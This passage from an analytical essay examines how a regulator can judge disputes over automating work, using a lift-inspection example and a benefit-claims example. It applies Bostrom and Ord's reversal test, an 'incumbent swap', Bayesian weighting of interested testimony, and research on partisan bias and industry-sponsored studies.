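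The rivals have changed since then. One managing partner in the study was sure that AI products "don't provide legal advice", but *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) describes lay people and autonomous AI agents increasingly giving legal and medical advice, translating and coding. Many of Abbott's settlements assume a rival occupation that can accept supervision or agree to a division of labour, and a client with a chatbot can do neither. The company that built the chatbot can, so it belongs on the map even if it says it doesn't want to practise law.

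In small interview studies from 2025 and 2026, people still separate their own work from AI's for reasons beyond income. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), 13 of 14 academics set limits on AI in peer review, the checking of research by other researchers before publication. They wanted people to keep making the judgements because a reviewer has to take responsibility for an evaluation and explain it. Peer reviewers are usually volunteers, so they are unlikely to be protecting their pay, although reviewing does give them influence. Keeping judgement with people also fits the harm they allege, since a named reviewer can answer for the verdict.

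Identity seems to matter too. *Evaluating Machine Expertise* (2025) found that graduate students who saw themselves mainly as managers readily handed technical work to AI and kept the managing, while those with artistic backgrounds handed over technical tasks and kept the design work. Each group kept the work it thought defined it. AI's abilities at the time can't fully explain these choices, because the two groups were protecting different work from the same technology.

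Some people test AI before deciding what it should do. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) studied people in bridge employment, meaning jobs taken between a main career and full retirement. Those whose new job resembled their old one tended to set firm limits on AI. Several who had moved to a different kind of work gave tasks to AI, compared the results with their own, and adjusted. A regulator learns more from limits based on such comparisons, though the people who set firm limits may know their field better.

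A profession's public position can differ from what its members do. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes a study of ten English-language teachers who valued AI for preparing materials but sometimes hid their use of it, because others might take it as a sign of incompetence. Their secrecy is a reason to look at the workplace before accepting a union's or an employer's account of it. The paper also reports interviews with 44 American legal professionals, who judged AI by their duties of competence, confidentiality and candour. A regulator can check matters covered by such duties, such as where a client's documents go.

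### Where the map misleads

A claim may be true even when the map helps explain why someone makes it. Doctors who accused their rivals of quackery were protecting their incomes, but some of their accusations were correct.

The turf explanation can also be applied too broadly. Faulconbridge and colleagues interpret resisting AI, giving up tasks to it, claiming new work and admitting technologists as partners all as ways for professionals to protect their interests. They may be right about these firms, but if every possible response counts as protecting turf, nothing a union does could show that it has another reason. The regulator can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count against the turf explanation, such as the union accepting the fire officers.

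Nnona gives a similar warning with an imagined contest in which robotics engineers displace surgeons. Analysts might attribute the outcome to scheming, lobbying or professional envy. He argues that each explanation could be partly true, but that even together they would be too simple because they ignore how the two professions developed and what made one of them vulnerable.

A review written thirty years after Abbott's book, and also titled *The system of professions*, describes the full theory as "baroque". The theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighing them, so a reader may be able to predict where contests will break out but not who will win. This matters less to a regulator, who decides the contest and mainly needs to know what each side stands to control.

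A more serious difficulty is that Abbott concentrates on rivalry between professions, while the inspectors' main opponents in the lift dispute are building owners, who aren't a profession. Other sociologists, including Magali Larson, Eliot Freidson and Keith Macdonald, pay more attention to how professions deal with the state, their clients and the owners of capital. Larson describes professions as turning scarce knowledge into social and economic rewards by monopolising a market. Nnona thinks the approaches are compatible, since a profession can gain control of its work by controlling knowledge. Abbott himself found, when he studied complaints about unqualified legal practice, that American lawyers competed chiefly with corporations and British lawyers with the state. The regulator's map should therefore show owners, clients and public bodies as claimants in their own right.

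People sometimes lose work without disputing it. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England, said that merchants in the City of London had practically stopped taking their commercial cases to the High Court and were using arbitrators instead. Abbott looked for a serious attack by lawyers on the arbitrators and found little evidence of one. A regulator who maps only the people who object would miss others who stand to lose work, such as lift mechanics who haven't realised that the manufacturer will want to service its own boxes.

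The map also starts from the present division of work. The regulator may correctly conclude that the union's remedy goes further than the harm requires and still not know whether monthly inspection by a person was ever a good arrangement.

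## Running a reversal test on a proposal to automate

The city has required twelve lift inspections a year for so long that twelve sounds like the safe number. When the owners ask for two, the union replies that fewer visits would be dangerous. The regulator can then ask about an increase nobody has proposed, such as weekly visits. If the union says 52 visits would be a waste, it is claiming that twelve is about right, and the regulator can ask how it knows.

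Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised this kind of question in *The Reversal Test* for an argument about human intelligence. Many writers thought that if doctors could safely make everyone cleverer, the results would be bad on balance, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask whether safely making everyone less clever would be good. Most of the critics would say no, so they must believe that the present level of intelligence is a *local optimum*, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.

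### Why today's value is unlikely to be the best one

The test needs a *parameter*, a quantity that can go up or down. When someone thinks moving it one way would have bad consequences overall, the tester asks whether moving it the other way would too. Anyone who rejects both moves has to explain why no change to the parameter would be an improvement. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

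On a graph of overall results, including cost, against the number of visits, the curve may have one peak or several, but nearly every point lies on a slope, where a small step uphill would help. Today's number would be at a peak only by coincidence unless somebody chose it for that reason, and twelve visits probably reflects the calendar more than how fast cables wear. Somebody may have found the peak on purpose, though, so the test only shifts the burden of proof. Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit, where people who think that both 50 and 70 would be worse should give a reason for 60. The blog concedes that asking people to justify their beliefs is banal, but in most disputes only the people who want a change have to do it.

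Bostrom and Ord rely on experiments to show that the suspicion of bias is reasonable. In one, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, one described as the status quo. Among customers who had a much more reliable supply than the rest, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

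People who live with power cuts may have bought torches and candles, so their preference for the status quo could be partly sensible. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study has other explanations, but say further experiments have ruled out many of them, such as the effort of switching or thinking the choice through. They are more cautious about another experiment, in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't an error. A regulator can't use that defence, because its job is to judge what is good for passengers.

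### Four answers that can meet the burden

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to justify rejecting both changes. They argue that all four fail for intelligence, but each can succeed elsewhere, and each has a counterpart in automation.

One reason to think the current level is best is adaptation. The human heart is probably about the right size relative to the body, because evolution would have weeded out worse ratios. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument only if the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same, evolution has had time to find the best value, and what evolution favoured is also good for people. Trial and error can similarly justify a rule. If the city began with four visits a year, counted the faults, and added visits until the extra ones found almost nothing, it has evidence that twelve is the right number. That evidence is weaker if the city ran its trials before anyone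 sold sensors, and there is no such evidence if the number came from a pay negotiation.

An objector can also answer the reversal test by pointing to the cost of changing. The metric system is better than American customary units, but the United States might lose more by switching than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate such costs, since a country bears them once and keeps the benefits. An objector who relies on this answer no longer claims that the present arrangement is best, and she would have to advise a new city, with no inspectors yet, to buy the box.

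The third answer is risk. If the possible gain is small and the possible loss is large, it can be prudent to leave things alone even when today's value is probably not the best. But the gains are uncertain as well as the losses, and Bostrom and Ord hold that uncertainty favours staying put only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They add that people find dangers easier to picture than benefits. The union can use this answer if it roughly estimates both the losses and the gains. It also has to count the risk in the present arrangement, under which a fault may go unnoticed for almost a month.

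The last answer comes from *person-affecting* ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we decide. On that view, we may have no reason to create cleverer people. The argument applies only loosely to automation, which rarely changes who will be born. The closest equivalent is the claim that a city owes more to 200 inspectors who built their lives around its rule than to passengers who will move there in ten years. Bostrom and Ord's reply, that existing people also gain from the change, applies here because today's passengers use the lifts.

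Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds that deliberation takes effort. He cycles the same way to each place because working out the best route every time would be tiresome. For the same reason, a regulator with six staff may reasonably keep one inspection interval for every lift in the city. Nebel also lists considerations that critics of the bias regard as irrelevant, including how long an arrangement has lasted and how much money has already gone into it. Defenders of old systems often appeal to the first, and managers who have just bought new software appeal to the second.

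### The double reversal test

An objector's estimate of risks and transition costs can itself be biased, so Bostrom and Ord built a further test in which the objector judges all the considerations together.

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water to stay as they are. If that seems absurd, the higher intelligence is acceptable, with its risks and side effects, and they conclude that there is a strong initial case for using the therapy even if the water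 had never been poisoned.

Philosophical Disquisitions distinguishes two meanings of "status quo" that appear in the story: today's value of the parameter, and whatever happens if nobody acts. Someone who protects today's value when the poison arrives but lets events take their course when it leaves has switched from the first meaning to the second.

Suppose software at a benefits office decides the simplest 300 of every 1,000 claims and caseworkers decide the rest. A supplier offers better software that could decide 500, and the caseworkers object. Now suppose a new law had made claims so complicated that the old software could handle only 100, and the office had bought the better software to get back to 300. If parliament then repealed the law, the better software could handle 500. Would the caseworkers want the office to hold it to 300?

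Objectors might want to hand the 200 claims back to a caseworker, and that wouldn't be absurd. Poisoning the water harms everyone, but handing back the claims harms nobody and takes one change to a setting. An office that believes people decide those claims better should do it. The double test therefore has less force here than in the original story, but it still catches an objector who says the better software would be a disaster and then admits she would leave it running.

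The double test can also obscure transition costs. Christian Weidemann, writing on the ethics of nanotechnology in 2009, objected that whether a change's benefits outweigh its costs may be the question that needs answering. Suppose the better software costs £50,000 to install. The office would pay that to avoid a loss of £80,000 under the complicated law. After the repeal, it would keep the software, which is now worth £10,000 more to it than the old one, because keeping it costs nothing. Both choices are sensible, but spending £50,000 to gain £10,000 would be foolish if the law had never changed. The test is sound only when rising above today's level is worth roughly as much as not falling below it. Bostrom and Ord call their conclusion a *prima facie* case, which leaves room for such exceptions, but a regulator would have to calculate the costs and benefits to spot them.

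### Choosing a parameter

For a proposal to automate, the parameter could be the share of cases that a person reviews, the number of staff, the minutes spent on each case or the number of visits a year. It must be able to both rise and fall. If caseworkers now decide every claim, the human share can't rise, and an objector who wants to keep it at 100% isn't claiming that an intermediate value is best. If staff spend 20 minutes on a claim, the office could instead ask whether 25 would be better and whether 15 would be worse. Some parameters, such as the number of pilots in a cockpit, change only in whole steps, which leaves few alternatives to ask about.

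Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. The best number of lift inspections could easily lie between two and 52 a year, so the regulator should ask about eleven and thirteen instead. A union that thinks eleven would be dangerous and thirteen pointless is claiming to know the best number to within one visit a year, and few unions have evidence for that.

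Suppose the union answers that thirteen visits a year would be better than twelve, and fourteen better still. It has passed the test, because it doesn't favour the present arrangement and so can't have status quo bias, but it has also asked for more paid work for its members. The test detects attachment to the way things are, not self-interest, which may lead the union to prefer a change, or to prefer the present for reasons other than habit. A passengers' charity with nothing to gain could fail the test because its members have never pictured anything but monthly visits. A regulator who relied on a reversal test to report that the union was "biased towards its jobs" would be misusing it.

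Challengers also pass the test easily. Only people who reject change in both directions have to justify their position, so owners who say that fewer visits are always better have nothing to explain. Bostrom and Ord accept that opponents could accuse enthusiasts of a bias in favour of the new, but their test doesn't check for it. The regulator has to question the owners' enthusiasm in some other way, for instance by asking why they want two visits and not one. If they answer that two sounded reasonable, their number has no better basis than the union's.

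### The incumbent swap

Many proposals replace people outright, so there is no quantity to raise or lower. The *incumbent swap* handles these cases. It adapts the reversal test to automation disputes, though Bostrom and Ord do not propose it. Suppose that the machine had always done the job, and that somebody now wanted to replace it with people who would perform exactly as today's workers do. Would the regulator approve the change on the same figures? Nebel gives a reason to ask this. He says that if we would stop preferring something on learning that it was not the status quo, that is good evidence of status quo bias.

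The swap is reliable only if the figures are accurate, and the incumbents' figures are often guesses. Lawyers, for example, have greatly overestimated how many of the relevant documents their own computer searches had found. The regulator should measure the people's performance as carefully as the machine's, and have somebody judge both sets of results without knowing which is which.

A regulator who runs the swap should also consider how hard the reverse change would be. Removing sensor boxes might take a week, while training 200 inspectors might take years, so a person could sensibly refuse the change in one direction and accept it in the other.

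Unlike the reversal test, the swap can reveal a taste for novelty if the regulator also puts the question to the challengers. An official who would replace caseworkers with software, and would also replace the same software with the same caseworkers, favors change for its own sake. The swap can't reveal a financial stake, because the company that sells the software would prefer software whichever was already in place, and the caseworkers' union would likewise prefer caseworkers.

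### A thousand benefit claims

In another invented office, caseworkers decide every claim, and a supplier proposes replacing them with software. The office tests both on past claims, and a panel of experienced staff determines the correct answer for each. Of every 1,000 applicants, 800 are entitled to the benefit and 200 are not. The office puts the cost of wrongly paying someone at £500, but people disagree about how bad it is to refuse someone who is entitled.

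| Per 1,000 claims | Caseworkers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused | 20 | 30 |
| Other people paid | 40 | 10 |
| All errors | 60 | 40 |
| Cost if a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong payment | £40,000 | £35,000 |
| Cost if it is four times as bad | £60,000 | £65,000 |

The software makes a third fewer errors, as the supplier will advertise, but it refuses ten more entitled people and wrongly pays 30 fewer others. It therefore does less harm only if one wrong refusal is less than three times as bad as one wrong payment. Someone who has lost a month's rent to a wrong refusal may think it is much more than three times as bad.

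In the reversed case, the software has always decided claims, and the caseworkers' union proposes to replace it with people, who would make 60 errors per 1,000 instead of 40. One objector to the software in the real office now says that no sane council would accept 20 more mistakes. She has probably been defending what she is used to. Another objector says he would bring in the caseworkers because a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong payment. He gives the same answer for the same reason in both cases, so his objection passes the test, though he may still be wrong about how much worse a wrong refusal is.

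A third objector points out that the change would cost £60,000 once, for moving records and retraining staff. If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong payment, the software saves £5,000 per 1,000 claims, so the office recovers its money after 12,000 claims, which takes a year at 1,000 claims a month. If parliament is going to abolish the benefit in six months, the objection is sound, and it would be equally sound if the office were proposing to replace software with caseworkers. If the benefit will last ten years, the objection fails.

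Counting wages changes the result. Suppose the software also saves £20 per claim in running costs, or £20,000 per 1,000 claims. It now comes out ahead unless a wrong refusal is more than seven times as bad as a wrong payment. The second objector put that figure at four, so the software comes out ahead on his own estimate. He can reply that the council shouldn't save money on administration if it means wrongly turning away ten more families. That is an argument about fairness, which neither the swap nor the arithmetic can settle.

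The trial may also be too small. If the office tried each method on a separate batch of 1,000 claims, the gap of ten in wrong refusals would have a standard error of about seven, so chance could easily have produced it. The second objector's case depends on that gap. The gap of 30 in wrong payments is more than four times its standard error and is almost certainly real. Testing each method on about 10,000 claims would settle whether the gap in wrong refusals is real too.

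Error totals don't show who bears the errors. Tired caseworkers probably make scattered mistakes, and a refused claimant who applies again may get a different person. The software might refuse the same 30 kinds of people every month, such as those with two part-time jobs or no fixed address. An objector can raise this without bias whether the status quo is caseworkers or software, and the office can check it by sorting the errors by type of claimant.

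The swap also compares only two arrangements, and a mixture may be better than both. The software could make the decisions, with caseworkers reviewing all 220 of its refusals, of which 30 are wrong and 190 are right. If they correct 20 of the 30 and wrongly approve 15 of the 190, the office ends up with ten wrong refusals and 25 wrong payments. That costs £22,500 if refusals are twice as bad and £32,500 if they are four times as bad, less than either method alone. This result depends on the caseworkers staying alert even though the software is usually right, so the office would have to keep checking their work.

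### Objections from philosophers

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord did not describe the burden of proof clearly enough, that they missed a way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Automation disputes give some support to each point. The regulator should say in advance what would meet the burden of proof. A reason to expect a loss in each direction, backed by some evidence, seems a fair requirement. The regulator can't require proof that twelve is the best possible number, since nobody could supply it. The four answers may not be the only good ones, so an objector with a fifth deserves a hearing.

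Bostrom and Ord restrict the test to consequences, so it has no direct bearing on an intrinsic objection, such as the view that only a human being should refuse another human being help. They also describe an exception involving equality. If everyone is equally well off, making one person better or worse off creates inequality. Similarly, if every district has the same number of caseworkers per claim, it is not suspicious for someone who cares about equal treatment to oppose both raising and lowering the number in one district.

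Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is more hostile. It accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof, which Nordmann places on whoever says that something should be done, and compares this with the tactics of creationists. It also accuses them of setting up a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. Nordmann was criticizing speculation about technologies that did not exist, so his argument applies less directly to a sensor box that a regulator can test on 400 lifts. It still suggests that the challenger should first produce some evidence that the change would help, and that the regulator should only then ask the objector to explain why today's value is best.

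Nordmann also denies that a human being is a collection of separate parameters to be optimised one at a time. Much work isn't either. Cutting the visits to two also reduces the practice inspectors need to keep recognising faults by ear, the number of trainees, and the chance that somebody notices water in the pit. A union that rejects both eleven and thirteen visits may be thinking of the whole arrangement. If so, it should say which other parts would change, so that the regulator can add them to the list of claims to check.

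A different defence is that it can be reasonable to prefer existing things. Nebel begins with the Coca-Cola Company, which in 1985 replaced its classic drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were furious at losing the old one. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. The Book of Job shows the idea's appeal. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, and nobody thinks that the new children make up for the old ones.

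Nebel argues that Cohen's principle helps people pass the reversal test. If a change in either direction would damage something valuable that now exists, someone who rejects both changes has a reason to do so, and that reason depends on the thing already existing. But he calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change can outweigh that reason.

This affects the incumbent swap more than it affects the original test. A town may have a guild of stained-glass makers whose craft is 400 years old. If machines had always made the town's windows, there would be no craft to lose, so someone could defend the guild in the real world and decline to found it in the imaginary one without contradicting herself. When an answer changes under the swap, the regulator should ask what exists in only one of the two worlds, and whether it is worth having for its own sake.

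Few things in an office or a lift shaft are worth preserving for their own sake. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right without any expense or confusion, and observes that many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the custom. The monthly lift inspection seems more like driving on the left than like a stained-glass window. An inspector who loves her trade has a reason to mind its disappearance, since, as Cohen recognises, people value some things because of their own special relation to them. But her attachment gives a passenger much less reason to accept a more dangerous lift.

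Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that status quo bias may contain some wisdom, since instincts that have lasted so long probably have some adaptive value. That is a reason to go slowly when nobody can foresee the dangers, but a poor one once a trial has measured them, because the instinct is not based on evidence about lifts.

### One standard of explanation or two

Objectors to automated decisions often say that nobody can explain how the software reached them. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that this can be a double standard. People ask for more openness from algorithms than humans provide, possibly because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. A caseworker who refuses a claim can write down a reason but may not know whether the claimant's accent affected her. Mario Günther and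 Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms than for people, for example in automated transport.

In the incumbent swap, software has always decided claims and the office now proposes to use caseworkers. Nobody would demand a record of what went on in the caseworkers' heads, but the public would probably ask for written reasons and a right of appeal. The office could offer both for the software's decisions, so the swap favours Zerilli and colleagues so far.

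But a caseworker who misreads a rule gets only her own claims wrong, while a fault in the software affects every claim until somebody notices. That is a good reason to examine the software more closely than any one person. An objector can show that scale is her real reason by asking for an equally close look at the office manual, which every caseworker has to follow. If she has never cared what is in the manual, she probably demands explanations of machines only because they are new.

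A higher standard can also be easier for software to meet. Suppose the office tells a claimant that it refused her because she had no proof of address. If software made the decision, the office can add the proof, rerun the claim and see whether the answer changes. It can't do that with a caseworker who remembers the claim.

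## Weighing testimony from people with a stake

The reversal test can show that the lift inspectors are attached to twelve visits a year, but not whether the regulator should believe them when they say the box is dangerous. A trial would help, though the regulator may have to decide before one ends. To work out how much weight to give the word of an expert with a stake, the regulator can use Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability.

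### What a stake does to the arithmetic

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 proposals like the owners' cause real harm and the other 700 are harmless. Before anyone testifies, the regulator should put the probability that the box is harmful at 0.30.

Suppose a disinterested expert, perhaps an engineer from abroad, objects to 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of harmless ones. She would object to 240 of the 300 harmful proposals and 70 of the 700 harmless ones. Of her 310 objections, 240 would be right, so her objection raises the probability of harm to 0.77. An inspector who would lose his job knows just as much but objects more freely, to 95% of the harmful proposals and 80% of the harmless ones.

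| Testimony | Among 300 harmful proposals | Among 700 harmless proposals | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert objects | 240 | 70 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Disinterested expert does not object | 60 | 630 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Interested expert objects | 285 | 560 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Interested expert does not object | 15 | 140 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. The odds of harm start at 3 to 7. The disinterested expert's objection has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 24 to 7, a probability of 0.77. The inspector's objection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19.

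If the inspector objected to every proposal, harmful or not, the ratio would be 1 and his objection would leave the probability at 0.30. A stake moves the weight of testimony towards zero, but the weight becomes negative only if he objects more often to harmless proposals than to harmful ones, as in Klement's anti-reliable process. This could happen, since inspectors might fight hardest against a box that works, expecting the owners to give up on one that doesn't. But a dangerous box gives them better arguments and also threatens their jobs, so the regulator should see evidence of such a pattern before treating an objection as a sign of safety.

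The most important number is how often the expert objects to harmless proposals. If the inspector objected to 40% of them instead of 80%, his objection would raise the probability of harm to 0.50. The regulator can estimate this rate from the union's record. Suppose the city has made 15 changes to its lift rules that turned out to be harmless. The rate is 80% if the union opposed 12 of them and 40% if it opposed six. Fifteen cases are few, and some changes may have been harmless only because the union won extra safeguards. Even so, a rough estimate from the record is better than a guess based on the union's character.

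The number of objectors matters less than it seems to. Ten interested inspectors who judged the box independently would together raise the probability to 0.71. But members of one union have the same stake, read the same newsletter, and have probably discussed the box at the same meetings. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, their ten objections carry only the weight of one.

The owners' testimony needs the same treatment. If the manufacturer calls 95% of harmless boxes and 80% of harmful ones safe, its assurance lowers the probability that the box is harmful only from 0.30 to 0.27. Adding the inspector's objection brings the probability back to exactly 0.30, so after two predictable statements the regulator knows no more about the box than it did before the hearing.

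### Testimony that costs the speaker something

The inspector's silence is much more informative than his objection. If he doesn't object, the probability of harm falls to 0.10, almost as far as when the disinterested expert doesn't object. He objects even to most harmless proposals, so his silence is unusual, and it is four times as likely when the box is harmless as when it is harmful.

A *statement against interest* is testimony that would harm the speaker's interests if believed. American federal courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if she thought they were true. Challengers also make such statements. If the manufacturer in the example admits that the box is harmful, which it would do for 20% of harmful boxes and 5% of harmless ones, the probability that the box is harmful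 rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

The regulator has to check that the statement really went against the speaker's interest. If a union stopped objecting because the owners guaranteed its members' jobs, it would probably have done so whatever the box could do. A union might also concede a trivial point to seem reasonable when it argues a larger one. Silence from somebody who has never examined the box is no evidence.

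Splits inside a threatened group are useful for the same reason. Delta's pilots, for instance, accepted two-pilot crews while pilots elsewhere were fighting for a third crew member. With the figures above, and assuming the inspectors judge independently, it takes about eight objections to offset one refusal to object. The regulator should therefore look for inspectors who haven't signed the union's letter and ask what they stand to lose. An inspector who retires next spring loses little by praising the box, and one with a job offer from the manufacturer gains by it. A secret ballot would show more than an open meeting, where an inspector who dissents can lose friends.

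### Talk and proof

Economists have studied how much statements from people with a stake can reveal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theoretical work into two approaches, one assuming that people can withhold information but can't lie about it, and the other that they can say anything.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) takes the second approach. In its model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose the box's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the union knows it. The regulator wants safeguards that match the danger. The union wants them ten points stricter, because stricter safeguards mean more work. Each side dislikes a decision more the further it is from what that side wants.

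The union can't credibly report the exact number. If the regulator believed it, the union would add ten, the regulator would learn to subtract ten, and the union would add more. But the union can credibly say "low" or "high". If "low" means below 30 and "high" means above 30, the regulator sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is 20, the union would like safeguards at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has a selfish reason to admit that the danger is low. The line between "low" and "high" falls at 30 because, at that level of danger, the union would like safeguards at 40, halfway between 15 and 65.

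Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this form in general. The sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and under further assumptions the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. In the lift example, a union that wanted safeguards only five points stricter could credibly distinguish three ranges. A union that wanted them 25 points stricter could convey nothing, and neither could one that wanted as many visits as possible, since it would say "high" every time. So the regulator should expect a rough grade from a union whose members also care about passengers, and shouldn't put much trust in a precise figure that nobody can check.

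Evidence that people can check works differently. Suppose the owners hold a test report giving the share of dangerous faults that the box missed, a whole number from 1% to 10%, all equally likely. They can hide the report but can't forge it. If they hide it, a naive regulator might assume the average, 5.5%, so owners with a result of 5% or better would publish. Knowing this, the regulator would assume that a hidden result was between 6% and 10%, averaging 8%, so owners with 6% or 7% would publish too. The reasoning continues until only owners with a result of 10% have nothing to gain by publishing. A shrewd regulator can therefore treat a missing report as a bad one, if it knows the report exists.

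In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked whether rivalry between the parties could bring out the information a less shrewd regulator needs. They found that rivalry isn't enough in general, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the union will want to publish whatever the owners hide to protect their case.

The union may not have the report, so the regulator should require the owners to hand over the box's raw records and the union to hand over the inspectors' logs. The two sides may also share a secret. If inspectors have been skipping visits, and the owners have been glad to keep their lifts running, neither side will say so, and the regulator will compare the box with an inspection schedule that nobody follows.

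Who supplies evidence matters much less when others can check it. The track workers' union counted defects from the railroads' own reports, and one driverless-car company publishes crash data that its critics can analyse. The supplier's stake is still a reason to ask what the evidence leaves out.

### Sincere witnesses with a side

Both economic models assume that the union knows the truth and chooses what to say about it. But many interested witnesses believe what they say, and the experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed suggest how they come to believe it.

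Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accurate guesses. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average the plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

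Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses shrank to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. The researchers had earlier tried warning people about the bias, which had no effect. The people they warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The writer Garth Sundem, who interviewed Loewenstein for a book, reported on a Scientific American blog that writing an essay about the other side's point of view didn't work either. He described the benefit of listing weaknesses more modestly, writing that it "helped a bit".

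The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes an earlier experiment that compared people who learned their side before reading the case with people who learned it afterwards. The researchers suspected that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment. People who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original.

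Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students argued an insider-trading case before classmates who played the judges. More than half of those assigned to the government's side predicted that it would win, against fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. Most had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Some students read a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", which made no detectable difference. *Role Induced Bias in Court* found a similar bias even after people had stopped playing prosecutor or defence counsel and stood to earn a substantial sum for an accurate prediction.

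These students had been attached for an hour to a side somebody else chose. An inspector chose his trade and may have spent thirty years in it, which probably strengthens his bias but also gives him knowledge the students lacked. Spamann also points out that a gap between two sides proves only that at least one of them is wrong. The union may be biased and the owners nearly right, or the reverse.

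A regulator who is good at spotting liars would therefore gain little by asking whether the inspectors are sincere. It would do better to have each side list the weaknesses in its own case before the hearing. Where possible, it should also collect estimates before people know which side they will be on. Inspectors who estimated last year how many faults a monthly visit misses, before anybody proposed the box, gave a better estimate than they are likely to give now.

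### Who paid for the study

Interested parties also commission research, and medicine has the best evidence on how that affects the results. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by source of funding. It found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the evidence for that figure was weaker. Their conclusions matched their own results less often.

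The reviewers found no sign that the sponsored studies were worse on the standard checks of method, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the industry bias comes from something the standard checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly dosed one, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also back the products most likely to work, which would produce some favourable results without any bias.

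A regulator can't use the ratio of 1.27 to decide how far to discount a sponsored study without knowing how often such studies favour products that don't work, and the reviewers had no separate way to identify those products. The regulator should look beyond the quality of the trial to the choices behind it. If the manufacturer reports that the box beat human inspectors, the regulator should ask which lifts it used, how long the inspectors had for each one, and whether there were other trials. It should ask the same questions about the union's research, since a union can also choose its comparison, for example by testing the box only in old lifts with wet pits.

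### When an accusation of bias is fair

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), thought it was sometimes legitimate to attack an argument by pointing to the arguer's interests, though the textbook view was that this is always a mistake. In one of his examples, a woman says that reports of damage from acid rain are exaggerated, and someone points out that she is president of a coal company. Walton thought this reply could be reasonable, because it gives listeners a reason to doubt that she has looked at both sides and to ask her harder questions. It becomes a fallacy when the critic treats it as a refutation of what she said.

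For Walton, much depends on the kind of conversation. Taking a side isn't a fault in itself. Nobody expects a union's negotiator to be balanced at the bargaining table, so calling her one-sided there adds nothing. Bias does matter when someone appears to be conducting an impartial inquiry but is secretly arguing for a client. If an engineer gives the lift regulator a supposedly independent safety assessment while on the manufacturer's payroll, the owners can't complain when the union points this out.

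Walton also expects the accuser to have evidence of bias. A financial stake is some evidence, but as the blood-donation experiments showed, people overestimate how much a payment sways others. Stronger evidence would be that the engineer left out a failed test, or has assessed thirty of the manufacturer's products and approved them all.

### Discounting too much

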